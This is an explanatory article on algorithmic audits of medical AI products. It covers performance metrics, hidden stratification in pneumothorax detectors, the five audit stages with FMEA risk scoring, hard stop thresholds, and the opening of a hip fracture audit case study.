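# Algorithmic audits of medical AI products: how they work, who documents what, and what can be enforced

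## What is an algorithmic audit of a medical AI product, and why is a good accuracy score not enough?

A medical AI product is software that uses machine learning to help with diagnosis, prediction, treatment or documentation of care. The term covers products whether or not the law classes them as medical devices. An algorithmic audit is a planned, documented examination of such a product, and of how people use it, against stated expectations. Artefacts are the materials auditors collect or produce during the audit, such as a set of test cases, a description of the training data, a list of known risks and the final report.

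The method came to medicine from the technology industry. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out a staged process for companies to audit the AI they build. It started from a software engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent check on whether software and the processes behind it follow the applicable rules, standards and plans. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted the process for health care. It focuses less on conformance to company principles and more on which errors a product makes, under what conditions, and what happens to patients as a result.

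The developer builds the product and is responsible for its design. The hospital, which here means any care organisation, puts the product into use, and its clinicians act on the output. Regulators decide whether the developer may sell the product. Outside assessors examine the product or the developer, and they include university researchers and the notified bodies that EU states designate to assess device manufacturers.

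### How an audit differs from other checks

Annalise Enterprise, a chest X-ray product from the Australian company Annalise-AI, is a useful example of how an audit differs from related checks. The findings it reports include pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse.

A validation study measures how well a product's output matches a reference standard. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, researchers at a trauma centre ran an earlier product of the same family on 1,404 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, using CT reports as the reference standard. The software identified pneumothorax better than the radiologists had, but they did better on fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade.

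In a premarket review, a regulator judges whether the developer's evidence supports sale for a stated purpose. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Annalise Enterprise after finding it "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market (FDA, 2025). In its summary, the company reports tests on 3,252 cases from four US hospital sites. The intended use, meaning the developer's statement of what the product does, for whom and in what setting, is narrow. The software moves suspicious films up the reading queue for patients aged 22 or over, and clinicians are not to use it to rule out a finding. A hospital elsewhere learns little from such a review about how the product will perform on its own X-ray machines.

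Routine monitoring starts once the product is in use. A hospital running Annalise Enterprise might count how many films the software flags each week and how often radiologists disagree with it. A jump in either number suggests that something has changed, perhaps the X-ray machine, but does not identify the cause.

Clinical audit, despite its similar name, is a different and older hospital practice. HQIP's *What is clinical audit?* (2026), from the body that oversees national clinical audits in England and Wales, describes a cycle in which staff measure care against "agreed and proven standards", act on the gaps and measure again. A clinical auditor might check whether patients with a pneumothorax were treated in line with guidelines, and any software involved would be incidental. Clinical audit also requires an agreed standard, but as Liu and colleagues point out, AI products often arrive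 together with new ways of organising care that have no such standard yet.

An algorithmic audit of Annalise Enterprise could draw on all of this material. A validation study can stop at a performance figure for the whole test set, but an audit looks for the conditions under which the product fails, such as small pockets of air or patients who cannot stand, and for who would be harmed. The auditor starts with the cases the product got wrong, then decides with the hospital or the developer what to do about them.

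### Who audits, and with what access

Employees of the developer carry out internal audits. They can work before launch, when changes are easy to make, and see training data and early versions of the model. But they report mainly to their employer, which raises questions about their independence.

A hospital can audit a product it is buying or already uses. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports one part of this work, a test of CXR-AID on the University of Tokyo Hospital's own emergency and intensive care patients. The hospital has used CXR-AID, a Fujifilm product, since April 2023. A hospital cannot rewrite the model, but it can restrict the product to certain patients, add human checks or switch it off.

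Independent auditors neither build nor use the product. For example, in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, two independent researchers, Kale and Bajwa (2026), tested five openly available research models that answer written questions about medical images. The same approach works on a commercial product if the auditor can get access to it.

Official inspectors act under legal powers and mostly examine the developer's procedures and records. According to Raji and colleagues, US law requires device makers to document every stage of design in a file so that others can audit it. The FDA's letter to Annalise-AI also listed duties that continue after clearance, including documenting design changes and reporting adverse events.

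How much of the system the auditor can access matters as much as who the auditor is. With black-box access, the auditor submits new cases and receives the outputs. White-box access adds the code and the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues consider white-box access rarely possible, because developers protect their intellectual property, and think black-box access gives most of the benefit. Raji and colleagues are more critical of black-box access, because auditors who see only outputs cannot inspect the training data or the internal decisions that led to a fault.

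Kale and Bajwa's work supports both views. They asked the models 6,048 yes/no questions about seven findings, and "yes" was the right answer to half of them. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" for all 432 films labelled as showing a pneumothorax, and for another 432 from a second collection in which radiologists had outlined the air. Black-box access was enough to show this. Because the models' parameters were public, the researchers could also train a simple classifier on the models' internal values, and it could pick out pneumothorax films. The models therefore contained some information about the finding that did not reach their answers. This does not prove that a small repair would bring it out, but it gives a developer a different place to look than if the models had contained no such information.

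### What the performance figures measure

A product that detects disease usually computes a score for each case and reports a finding if the score is above a threshold, called the operating point. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the product reports, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not report. Annalise-AI's summary for the FDA gives both figures for pneumothorax at five operating points. The table applies the figures for the lowest and highest operating points to a hypothetical 10,000 films, of which 200 show a pneumothorax.

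| | Operating point 0.200 | Operating point 0.400 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, flagged | 194 | 181 |
| Pneumothorax, missed | 6 | 19 |
| No pneumothorax, flagged | 1,156 | 323 |
| No pneumothorax, not flagged | 8,644 | 9,477 |
| Sensitivity | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy (share of all films correct) | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| Share of flagged films that show a pneumothorax | 14% | 36% |

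At the higher operating point, radiologists get 833 fewer false alarms, but the product misses 13 more cases. Whether that is better depends on how soon someone will read the unflagged films.

Accuracy is the least informative row. Software that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of these films, a higher accuracy than in either column. The last row, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the disease is. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports that another commercial product, AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray, had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% for pneumothorax in a group of patients of whom 2% had the condition. Only 23% of its pneumothorax alerts were correct.

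Developers often quote a single figure, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible operating point. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

AUC = P(score of diseased case > score of healthy case), with ties counting as half.

An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Annalise Enterprise has an AUC of 0.984 for pneumothorax. This value applies to both columns of the table because AUC does not depend on the operating point, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many cases the product will miss at the operating point the hospital uses.

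### Why averages mislead

All of these figures are averages over a test set, and they can be misleadingly good. One cause is a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data without being part of it. A model that relies on such a cue still scores well if the test data contain it too. Liu and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that may learn to detect the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles, and a COVID-19 model that other researchers misled with the "left" and "right" markers on chest X-rays.

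Dataset shift is a difference between the data behind the model and the data it meets in use. Liu and colleagues list five kinds:

- Population shift: the patients differ, for example in age.
- Prevalence shift: the disease is more or less common.
- Manifestation shift: the disease looks different, perhaps because patients arrive at a later stage.
- Acquisition shift: the scanners or imaging techniques differ.
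- Annotation shift: the people who label the cases apply different criteria.

A medical AI product's performance can vary widely between test groups. For one product that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, reported specificity ranged from 73% to 92% across ten groups. In one collection of brain scans, the biggest differences between unprocessed images came from the site where they were scanned, so a model trained on such images could learn to recognise the hospital.

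Even without any shift, a test set can contain a subgroup in which the product does badly and which nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the best-known demonstration. They took a neural network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 films from 30,805 patients. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist then looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. After the radiologist had labelled the test films for drains, the team calculated the AUC again for each group. With a drain it was 0.94, and without one it was 0.77. (The 0.87 is not an average of the two. Weighted by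 the number of pneumothorax cases they would give 0.91, but AUC also depends on which healthy films enter the comparison.)

Chest drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax films, and these plastic tubes are much easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Drains are the usual treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed and treated. A hospital would install a detector for the patients without drains, who may have a life-threatening condition that nobody has noticed, but they made up only a fifth of the pneumothorax cases behind the overall score.

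Later work supports the explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two public collections that models gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The fault is avoidable, though. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues reduced the bias by marking the pneumothorax itself in the training images (*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, 2021). Annalise-AI trained its product to recognise 124 findings, including drains as a separate finding. In the developer's test of 2,557 X-ray studies, Seah, Tang and colleagues found no meaningful loss of AUC in patients without drains (*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, 2021). This is good but not conclusive evidence that the product avoids this particular weakness, because the test included only 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain and the X-rays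 came from the same population as the training data.

Features other than the drain can matter more. In the Tokyo test, CXR-AID's sensitivity varied with the size of the air pocket. Nakamura and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 61.0% overall, 97.4% for pockets deeper than 35 millimetres and 44.9% for smaller ones. An auditor who checked only for drains would have missed this pattern, because the proportion of cases with a drain was nearly the same among those the product detected (45%) and those it missed (42%). Doctors can often leave small pockets alone and observe the patient, so the overall figure made the product look worse than it was for the patients most likely to need a drain.

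Averages can also put products in the wrong order. Of the five models that Kale and Bajwa tested, MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but found 38% of the pneumothoraces. Lingshu scored 62% overall and found 67%. Lingshu also raised more false alarms, on 25% of healthy films in the second collection compared with 5% for MedGemma. A buyer would have to weigh missed pneumothoraces against false alarms, and the overall scores don't show that trade-off.

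Subgroup testing, which measures performance separately in different kinds of patient or case, is the obvious remedy, but it works only for subgroups that somebody has thought of or recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that tests by recorded patient attributes cannot detect failures tied to image properties that no clinical record contains. Software can help find such unrecorded subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a program sort the pneumothorax films into clusters by the network's internal values, without any drain labels. Drains were present in 17% of films in the cluster with many errors and 84% of films in the cluster with few. The same technique produced no useful clusters in a collection of limb X-rays, and a person still has to look at the clusters and recognise what the films have in common.

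### Errors and failure modes

Liu and colleagues call any inaccurate output an algorithmic error, including outputs that fall short of expected performance and those that could cause harm if nobody catches them in time. A failure mode is a pattern in such errors, "the tendency to malfunction in the presence of certain conditions". For example, a single missed pneumothorax is an error, while the ChestX-ray14 network's tendency to miss pneumothoraces in patients without chest drains is a failure mode, which will cause the same error whenever the network reads such a patient's X-ray.

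Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error when it clearly comes from a flawed decision process. If the network flags a pneumothorax because it has detected the tube, the answer is right and would count as a success in the table above. They call it an error because the network has a high risk of giving wrong answers when the tube is absent.

Auditors can rarely establish the reason for a single output, but they can test for reasons across many cases, even with black-box access. Kale and Bajwa replaced each film with another patient's film for which the correct answer was the opposite, and separately made trivial changes to the original, such as a rotation of two degrees. A model that relies on the relevant part of the image should change its answer after the swap and keep it after the trivial change. They scored this as

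grounding = P(answer changes after swap) − P(answer changes after trivial edit),

and obtained 0.46 for Lingshu and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL. The models' written explanations were a much poorer guide. On films that did show a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL correctly described the sign that a radiologist would look for, and then stated that it was absent.

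## What happens at each stage of the medical algorithmic audit?

The medical algorithmic audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. Liu and colleagues took them from Raji and colleagues' SMACTR framework, which is named after the initials of the stages.

In SMACTR, auditors check whether a product meets ethical principles the company has declared, such as fairness or privacy, and their findings can lead the company to abandon the product. The framework borrows from three older industries. Checklists, tracing each requirement through to the design, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) come from aerospace. In FMEA, a team maps a process, lists how each step could fail and ranks the failures by risk. The intended use and the design history file come from device makers, and the internal auditor who can see any record and question anyone in the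 organisation comes from finance.

Raji and colleagues also label each document by who produces it. The product team provides the product requirements and the company's principles, and later the descriptions of the model and its data. The auditors write an ethical review, a social impact assessment, a checklist of the documents they expect and the final report. Auditors and engineers together draw up the plan for fixing faults.

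Liu and colleagues kept the five stages, the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the adversarial tests and the rule that every stage must produce documents. They dropped the statement of principles, the ethical review, the social impact assessment and a chart of ethical risks. They reasoned that medical AI products share the purpose of improving health outcomes and distributing care fairly. They added a statement of intended impact, a map of the clinical task, error analysis, subgroup testing and separate remedies for developers and users.

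In SMACTR, auditors carry out an ethical review before any testing to decide whether the product is a good idea at all. In a hypothetical example from Raji and colleagues, auditors might recommend cancelling a tool that screens families for child abuse, however well the model performs. In the medical version, the decision to stop comes mainly at the end and depends mainly on errors, so a product that is accurate but unwelcome to patients could pass.

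### Who does what

In SMACTR, the auditors work for the developer, but Liu and colleagues wrote their version for hospitals as well. The table summarizes how their version divides the tasks.

| Stage | Developer and hospital | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | | Define the intended use; anticipate the intended impact | Identify the intended use; define the intended impact |
| Mapping | Map the product and its data flow; rank the risks | Identify known risks from published and unpublished evidence and from knowledge of the training data | Identify known risks from published evidence; map the clinical task and its risks |
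| Artefact collection | Gather the two statements, the FMEA, the data flow diagram, the product, a model summary, test data and earlier evaluations | Describe the training and test data | Describe the data from local use |
| Testing | Analyse errors; test subgroups | Run adversarial tests | Run adversarial tests if possible |
| Reflection | Write and share the summary report | Retrain the model, move the operating point, or change the workflow or intended use | Add human oversight, modify or limit use, or withdraw the product |

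The table has no column for regulators, and Liu and colleagues give them no task in the audit itself. They do want auditors to report errors to regulators, and they note that a developer who changes a product substantially may need a new regulatory review. But nobody outside the two parties checks whether the audit took place or was done well.

They would prefer developers and hospitals to audit jointly. Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) published a plan for such an audit of DERM, a Skin Analytics product that sorts patients with suspected skin cancer at University Hospitals Birmingham. The clinical team and the developer would go through the five stages together. Researchers would also interview the participants about whether the process helped them detect and report safety problems, and how it fitted with the hospital's existing audits.

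### Scoping: what is the product for?

The developer states the intended use, as regulators require. The hospital compares this statement with the patients, staff and clinical pathway it has in mind. The hospital also writes down the intended impact, the change in care or health outcomes it wants from the product at its own site. A developer can in theory anticipate this impact, but two hospitals may buy the same product for different reasons and would then measure success differently.

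Suppose a hypothetical product looks for bleeding on head CT scans. Its intended use is to move suspicious scans of adults up the radiologist's queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. One hospital might want radiologists to reach scans with bleeding within 15 minutes at night. Another, which has no brain surgeons, might want to transfer patients sooner. If junior doctors at either hospital sent patients home because the product had not flagged their scans, they would be using it outside its intended use. Liu and colleagues treat a mismatch like this, or a vague statement of intended use, as grounds for a targeted search for errors later in the audit.

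The auditor also names outcomes too severe ever to accept, as surgeons already do with operating on the wrong limb. For the CT product, one such outcome might be attaching a result to the wrong patient's scan. This stage produces an intended use statement and an intended impact statement, and the auditor returns to both when judging the test results.

### Mapping: where could it fail?

The auditor first identifies the people and materials the audit needs. The people include developers, users and clinical experts, preferably with experience of the product. The materials include test cases with correct answers, the product's outputs on those cases, and labels for things other than the disease, such as the patient's age or the scanner. The auditor needs these extra labels to test subgroups later.

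The auditor then maps the product and the clinical task. The product map covers the product's known faults, the faults of similar products, and how the software selects and prepares its input, which published studies sometimes describe poorly. The clinical task map covers what happens before and after the product runs, which safeguards would catch an error, how staff behave, and what an error would do to the patient. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing the connections as a causal diagram to help the auditor decide what else to measure.

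Evidence from radiotherapy supports mapping the task as well as the software. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic workflow for proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. Of the 44 failure modes they examined, 33 arose from people, procedures, communication or the way staff interacted with the equipment.

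For the CT product, the pathway might have five steps:

1. A doctor orders a scan.
2. A radiographer takes it.
3. The hospital network sends the images to the product.
4. The product scores the scan and moves it up the queue if the score is above the operating point.
5. A radiologist reads the scans in queue order and phones the doctor about any bleeding.

The team then asks how each step could fail and scores the failures. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), which reports the hip fracture audit that Liu and colleagues use as their example, scores severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene, and 4 meant possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust. An occurrence of 1 meant at most once in six months, and 4 meant several times a day. For the CT product, we assume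 that a severity of 2 means a delay without injury and 3 a temporary injury, and that an occurrence of 2 means about once a month and 3 about once a week. Three of the failures might then score as follows.

| Failure | Consequence | Severity | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product misses a thin bleed at the edge of the brain (step 4) | The scan waits its turn while the patient gets worse | 4 | 2 | 8 |
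| A transfer fault attaches a result to another patient's scan (step 3) | A scan with bleeding waits, and nobody knows to look for it | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The product rejects scans from one scanner and displays a warning (step 3) | Staff sort those scans by hand, which takes longer | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last column is the risk priority number. Liu and colleagues do not prescribe how to combine the scores, but the usual way is to multiply them, often with a third score for detection:

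risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

The hip fracture auditors did not score detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly all the failures would have received the same score. Teams that do score it need to agree on the direction of the scale. In *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (2025), a high score means that a failure is hard to detect. Liu and colleagues at one point use "high for detection" to mean that a failure is easy to detect, and multiplying scores on that scale would put the hardest-to-detect failures at the bottom of the list.

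### What the risk priority number can and cannot do

The missed bleed ranks first in the table, which seems right. The other two failures tie at 4 (4 × 1 and 2 × 2), although one could kill a patient and the other takes up some staff time. A harmless nuisance that occurred several times a day would also score 4.

The scores are ranks, so multiplying two of them gives a number with no fixed meaning. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Even the order of the failures can depend on which numbers the team assigns to the levels. Suppose a fourth failure caused a temporary injury every week. It would score 3 × 3 = 9 and overtake the missed bleed. If the team had labelled the same four levels of severity 1, 2, 3 and 5, the missed bleed would score 10 and return to first place.

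Emert and colleagues write that the method's known limitations include arithmetic on ranks, distorted priorities, poor reproducibility and problems with thresholds of acceptability. Agreeing on a score as a team can also hide how much the members disagreed. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored each failure separately, then agreed on a score with their team and kept no formal record of the differences.

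Liu and colleagues reply that the number only ranks risks. They call its value arbitrary, say that it does not measure safety, and warn against using a threshold to decide which risks are acceptable. They see the benefit of an FMEA as making people think through the failures, and say the number can be used to decide which failures to address first and as a baseline for the next audit.

Some hospital teams do set thresholds for the risk priority number. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* (2025) describes an FMEA that multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 10. Based on its own department's experience, the team classed any number below 125 as low risk and required staff to reduce any above 250. A failure with the highest possible severity, an occurrence score of 3 and a detection score of 4 gets 120, so it counts as low risk. Limits also vary between hospitals. *Use of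 Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEAs in hospital care for children and adolescents, records high-risk cut-offs of 65, 150 and 212.5. Part of the difference comes from the scales, since the highest possible number was 500 in the study that used 65 and 1,000 in the study that used 150.

The surface guidance team used its cut-off of 100 differently, to choose a manageable number of failures for detailed study. This is closer to what Liu and colleagues recommend.

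Their reply addresses the misuse of the number as a safety limit, but not the ties and reversals, which affect the ranking. An auditor can reduce these problems by keeping the separate scores visible and reviewing every failure of the highest severity, whatever its number. The list of unacceptable outcomes from the scoping stage would also put the CT result on the wrong patient's scan near the top, despite its score of 4. Comparisons are more reliable when the same team uses the same written scale. Emert and colleagues scored proton therapy without patient-specific checks and then with each of three checking methods, and compared the percentage reductions in risk score. They caution that even these percentages are not estimates of clinical risk.

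A team can only score the failures it has listed. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026) describes an attempt to find more of them for an automated radiotherapy planning tool. Physicists and software developers each asked a language model of their choice for failure modes that earlier studies had not captured. They varied their prompts to get as many ideas as possible, since they did not need repeatable answers. A team would still have to judge which of the suggested failures could happen in its own clinic.

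### Artefact collection: what evidence is there?

In the third stage, the auditor works through a checklist of documents and materials. Besides the statements and the FMEA, the checklist includes a summary of the model and its version, the results of earlier tests, and a diagram of how data moves from the scanner to the model. The diagram should also show which images the software discards and how someone could trace them. If the product has several components, such as one that outlines the brain and another that looks for blood, the auditor collects documents for each.

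Raji and colleagues found that such records may be scattered across teams or missing. An internal auditor can sometimes make the product team write missing ones afterward, but a hospital has to ask the developer for them.

Data from everyday use are the most relevant to a hospital, but they often lack the correct answers needed to check the product's output. Radiologists read every scan that the CT product handles, so the hospital learns about most of the misses. But if a product is used to select patients for a further test, nobody may find out what happened to the patients who weren't selected. For these cases, Liu and colleagues suggest weaker sources, such as adverse event reports and user feedback, provided that the auditor states their limits.

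They consider access to the complete training data "a low priority in an algorithmic audit". A deep learning model can make almost no errors on its training cases and still do badly in a hospital, so its training errors are a poor guide to its errors in use. The datasets are also very large, and developers guard them because they are commercially valuable.

The disagreement is about whether a description of the data can replace the data itself. Liu and colleagues write that datasets are of primary importance to a product's performance and its likely failure modes. They want developers to supply a datasheet, a structured description of how they collected and labelled the data, because it can reveal that some group of patients is under-represented. *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* (2026), a review of guidance for developers,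 likewise recommends documenting the whole data pipeline and lists the medical algorithmic audit among its sources.

For finding failures, it often can. A radiologist exposed the pneumothorax detector's reliance on chest drains from the test films alone.

A description is a poorer substitute when the auditor wants to know why a product fails, or when the test set contains too few cases to reveal a failure. A datasheet contains only what the developer noticed. One listing ages, sexes and diagnoses would not have mentioned drains. Labels are a particular concern. Oakden-Rayner writes in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021) that people commonly blame training data for unexpectedly poor performance in practice, and that labelling errors do more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. If the people labelling the CT scans had regularly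 missed thin bleeds, the product would have learned to miss them too, and a datasheet would probably not say so. Oakden-Rayner is also a senior author of the medical algorithmic audit, so the two positions are presumably meant to fit together.

Another reason to ask about training data is that a test is too easy if it includes patients from whom the model has already learned. A hospital that once supplied scans to the developer can rule this out only if it knows which patients were in the training set. On balance, Liu and colleagues are right that an auditor can start without the complete data. But a datasheet alone is not enough for an audit that has to explain a failure. A sample of labelled training cases and a check for overlapping patients would supply much of the missing information and be far easier to provide than full access.

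### Testing: which cases go wrong?

Liu and colleagues consider testing the most important stage apart from acting on the results. They also consider it the hardest to standardise, because every product has its own risks. They describe three testing methods.

#### Exploratory error analysis

The auditor examines every error in the test set, taking missed cases and false alarms separately. If the product predicts a quantity, such as a drug dose, the auditor examines the cases where the prediction was furthest from the correct value. The auditor looks for what the errors have in common, and for single errors that no competent clinician would make. Comparing the errors with correct cases helps, because a feature that appears in half of the errors means little if it also appears in half of the correct cases.

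Auditors can use saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected the output, and clustering programs, which group similar cases. Liu and colleagues consider these tools useful for exploration but weak evidence on their own. In the hip fracture audit, saliency maps often failed to highlight a visible fracture line even when the model had correctly reported the fracture. The work depends mainly on an expert taking the time to examine cases. Oakden-Rayner's thesis concedes that this is slow but argues that no reliable automated substitute existed in 2021.

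#### Subgroup testing

Patient-specific analysis uses characteristics that researchers record anyway, such as age, sex, ethnicity or hospital, so it takes little extra work. The comparison of a retinal screening product across ten groups of patients was a patient-specific analysis.

Task-specific analysis uses groups that a clinical expert defines in advance because they matter for the task. For the hip fracture audit, a radiologist listed fracture types by location and by how far the bone had shifted, then labelled the films. Groups can also be technical, such as the scanner, or combine several characteristics, such as older women. Some deserve attention because an error would be unusually harmful. A skin product that confuses infected with non-infected lesions could lead a doctor to prescribe a steroid cream, which often makes an infection worse. Labelling takes expert time, so the auditor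 uses the FMEA to decide which groups to label first. For the CT product, thin bleeds would be an obvious choice.

The remaining groups come from the error analysis. If the auditor notices that several missed bleeds occurred in patients with an old skull fracture, someone has to label old fractures in the whole test set, including the scans that the product got right, before the auditor can calculate an error rate for that group. The hip fracture auditors did this for abnormal bones after seeing them too often among the errors.

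Comparing the product with clinicians on the same cases helps explain why it does worse on a particular group. If radiologists also do worse on that group, the cases may simply be hard, but if only the product does, the problem is more likely to be in the model.

These results are all leads that the auditor still has to confirm. Subgroups are often tiny. If the CT product missed 3 of 6 bleeds in patients with old fractures, the miss rate would be 50%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 88%. With 30 misses among 60 such patients, the interval would narrow to between 37% and 63%. Auditors also look at many groups, and some will seem bad by chance. If a product performed equally well in 20 independent groups and the auditor tested each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. And if the auditor picked out a group because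 of its errors, those same errors cannot serve as independent proof of a problem.

For these reasons, Liu and colleagues want auditors to confirm a suspected weakness in a new, sufficiently large sample. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran no significance tests on subgroups in the hip fracture audit. They accept that such findings may look statistically unreliable, but say the purpose is to discover possible dangers. That is a reasonable argument for looking at subgroups, but it doesn't settle what a hospital should do while it waits for more cases. If the possible outcome for a group is severe, a temporary human check is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

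#### Adversarial testing

In computer security, adversarial testing means attacking a system as a hostile outsider would. Raji and colleagues widened the term to any input the auditor designs to provoke a failure, and used the FMEA as a source of ideas. Medical auditors usually worry less about attackers. They alter a case and check whether the output responds as it should, as Kale and Bajwa did with swapped and rotated films. The researchers who misled a COVID-19 model with the markers on chest X-rays also misled it with the position of the patients' shoulders.

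An auditor of the CT product could tilt a scan slightly, blur it as if the patient had moved, or add harmless calcium deposits, which look bright on CT, like fresh blood. This requires a way to submit altered cases, which is why "if possible" appears in the table for hospitals. A hospital without such access can gather real scans that have the troublesome feature. Simulated cases are easier to produce in large numbers, but unrealistic ones can cause failures that no real patient's scan would. Raji and colleagues recommend updating the FMEA with the results, so that test findings replace some of the guesses about how often a failure occurs.

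### Reflection: what should change?

The auditor now compares the test results with the intended use and intended impact, and recommends whether use can continue. An error rate that is acceptable in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan within the hour may be unacceptable in one where scans wait until morning. Liu and colleagues ask auditors to report errors to regulators even if a safeguard caught them before they did harm, because another hospital may lack that safeguard.

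Developers can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, give existing examples more weight, or create simulated ones. They can also move the operating point without retraining. One setting may not suit every site, as the hip fracture auditors found when they tried their model on X-rays from a second hospital. Developers can also change how the software prepares images, require more training for users, or narrow the intended use to exclude the patients for whom the product fails.

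Hospitals can change how the product is used. They can add human checks, for everyone or only for the groups in which the product does worse. They can make the input more uniform, for instance by standardising the markers on X-rays. They can also restrict the product to certain patients or withdraw it.

Restriction works only if staff can recognise the affected patients before the product runs. A radiographer can divert patients whose notes mention an old skull fracture, but not patients with thin bleeds, because the purpose of the scan is to find the bleed. For patients with thin bleeds, the hospital would need a different safeguard, such as a maximum waiting time for scans that the product has not flagged. Liu and colleagues also warn that restriction can create a two-tier service in which some groups of patients receive worse care. Withdrawal also causes problems if staff have come to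 rely on the product, and the hospital should weigh these against the harm of continuing to use it.

### Hard stop thresholds

Liu and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on a hard stop threshold, a minimum level of performance, because decisions to withdraw a product are difficult to make under pressure. If monitoring shows that the product has fallen below the threshold, the hospital stops using it immediately. This is consistent with their warning about the risk priority number, because that number depends on a team's estimates, while a hard stop depends on measured performance. They describe such thresholds as common in the use of medical devices, but the page they cite is about FDA recalls, corrections and removals, which is weak support.

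Choosing a threshold that reacts to real deterioration but not to chance is difficult. Suppose the hospital sees 20 patients with bleeding a month and will stop using the CT product if its sensitivity in any month is below 90%, which means three or more misses. If the product's true sensitivity stayed at 95%, it would still miss three or more in about 8% of months, and the chance of at least one needless stop in a year would be 61%. If its true sensitivity fell to 85%, the rule would fail to react in about 40% of months. Pooling several months of data reduces both kinds of mistake but delays the response. A hospital could combine a pooled threshold with an immediate stop after any event on its list of unacceptable outcomes.

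Some developers already publish targets. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* summarises the performance of the company's product, DERM, from December 2023 to the end of 2025. It draws on reports from post-market surveillance, the safety and performance data a company collects once a product is on sale. Published targets make a decline easier for outsiders to see, but a target becomes a hard stop only when somebody has agreed to switch the product off for missing it.

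### The summary report and the next audit

The audit summary report brings together the artefacts, the FMEA, the datasets, the test results, the plans for reducing risk and the final decisions. It should also include lessons that apply to other products. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share and discuss the report openly. Clinicians should hear about any finding that affects care, and when a developer changes the product, users should learn what changed and ideally why. Liu and colleagues do not ask for the report to be published, so another hospital using the same product might never see the findings.

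In SMACTR, the report summarizes a larger file, which a later reader can use to reconstruct the main decisions and events in the product's development. That detail matters when a fault comes to light years later and someone has to establish who knew about it.

Liu and colleagues end the process with a plan for a re-audit but set no interval. A hospital can use the error rate before launch to help decide how closely to watch the product and how soon to audit it again. The next auditors repeat the scoring on the same scales, collect the records of any new versions and check whether the agreed changes took place. For the CT product, they would check whether unflagged scans now reach a radiologist within the maximum waiting time, and whether patients with thin bleeds still wait too long.

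## What have audits of medical AI products found, and did the findings change anything?

Audits and other outside tests have found serious faults in medical AI products that looked accurate on average. Some developers later changed their products, but there is little evidence on whether the findings caused the changes or whether patients did better afterwards.

The fullest published example of a medical algorithmic audit concerns a hip fracture detector that was still at the research stage. Two other well-known examinations, of a care-management algorithm and a sepsis alert, did not follow the five audit stages, but they show more about how developers respond because both products were in wide use.

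### The hip fracture audit

Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture need further scans because the first X-ray is inconclusive. About a third of those patients have a fracture. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues built a neural network to get more information from the first X-ray. They trained it on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, of which 4,861 showed a fracture. Most of the auditors had also developed the network, so the audit was internal.

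The team first compared the network with five radiologists on 400 new X-rays, half of them with a fracture. The network had an AUC of 0.994 and the radiologists had 0.969. At its operating point, the network missed nine of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. The best figures for any radiologist were 94.5% and 97.5%.

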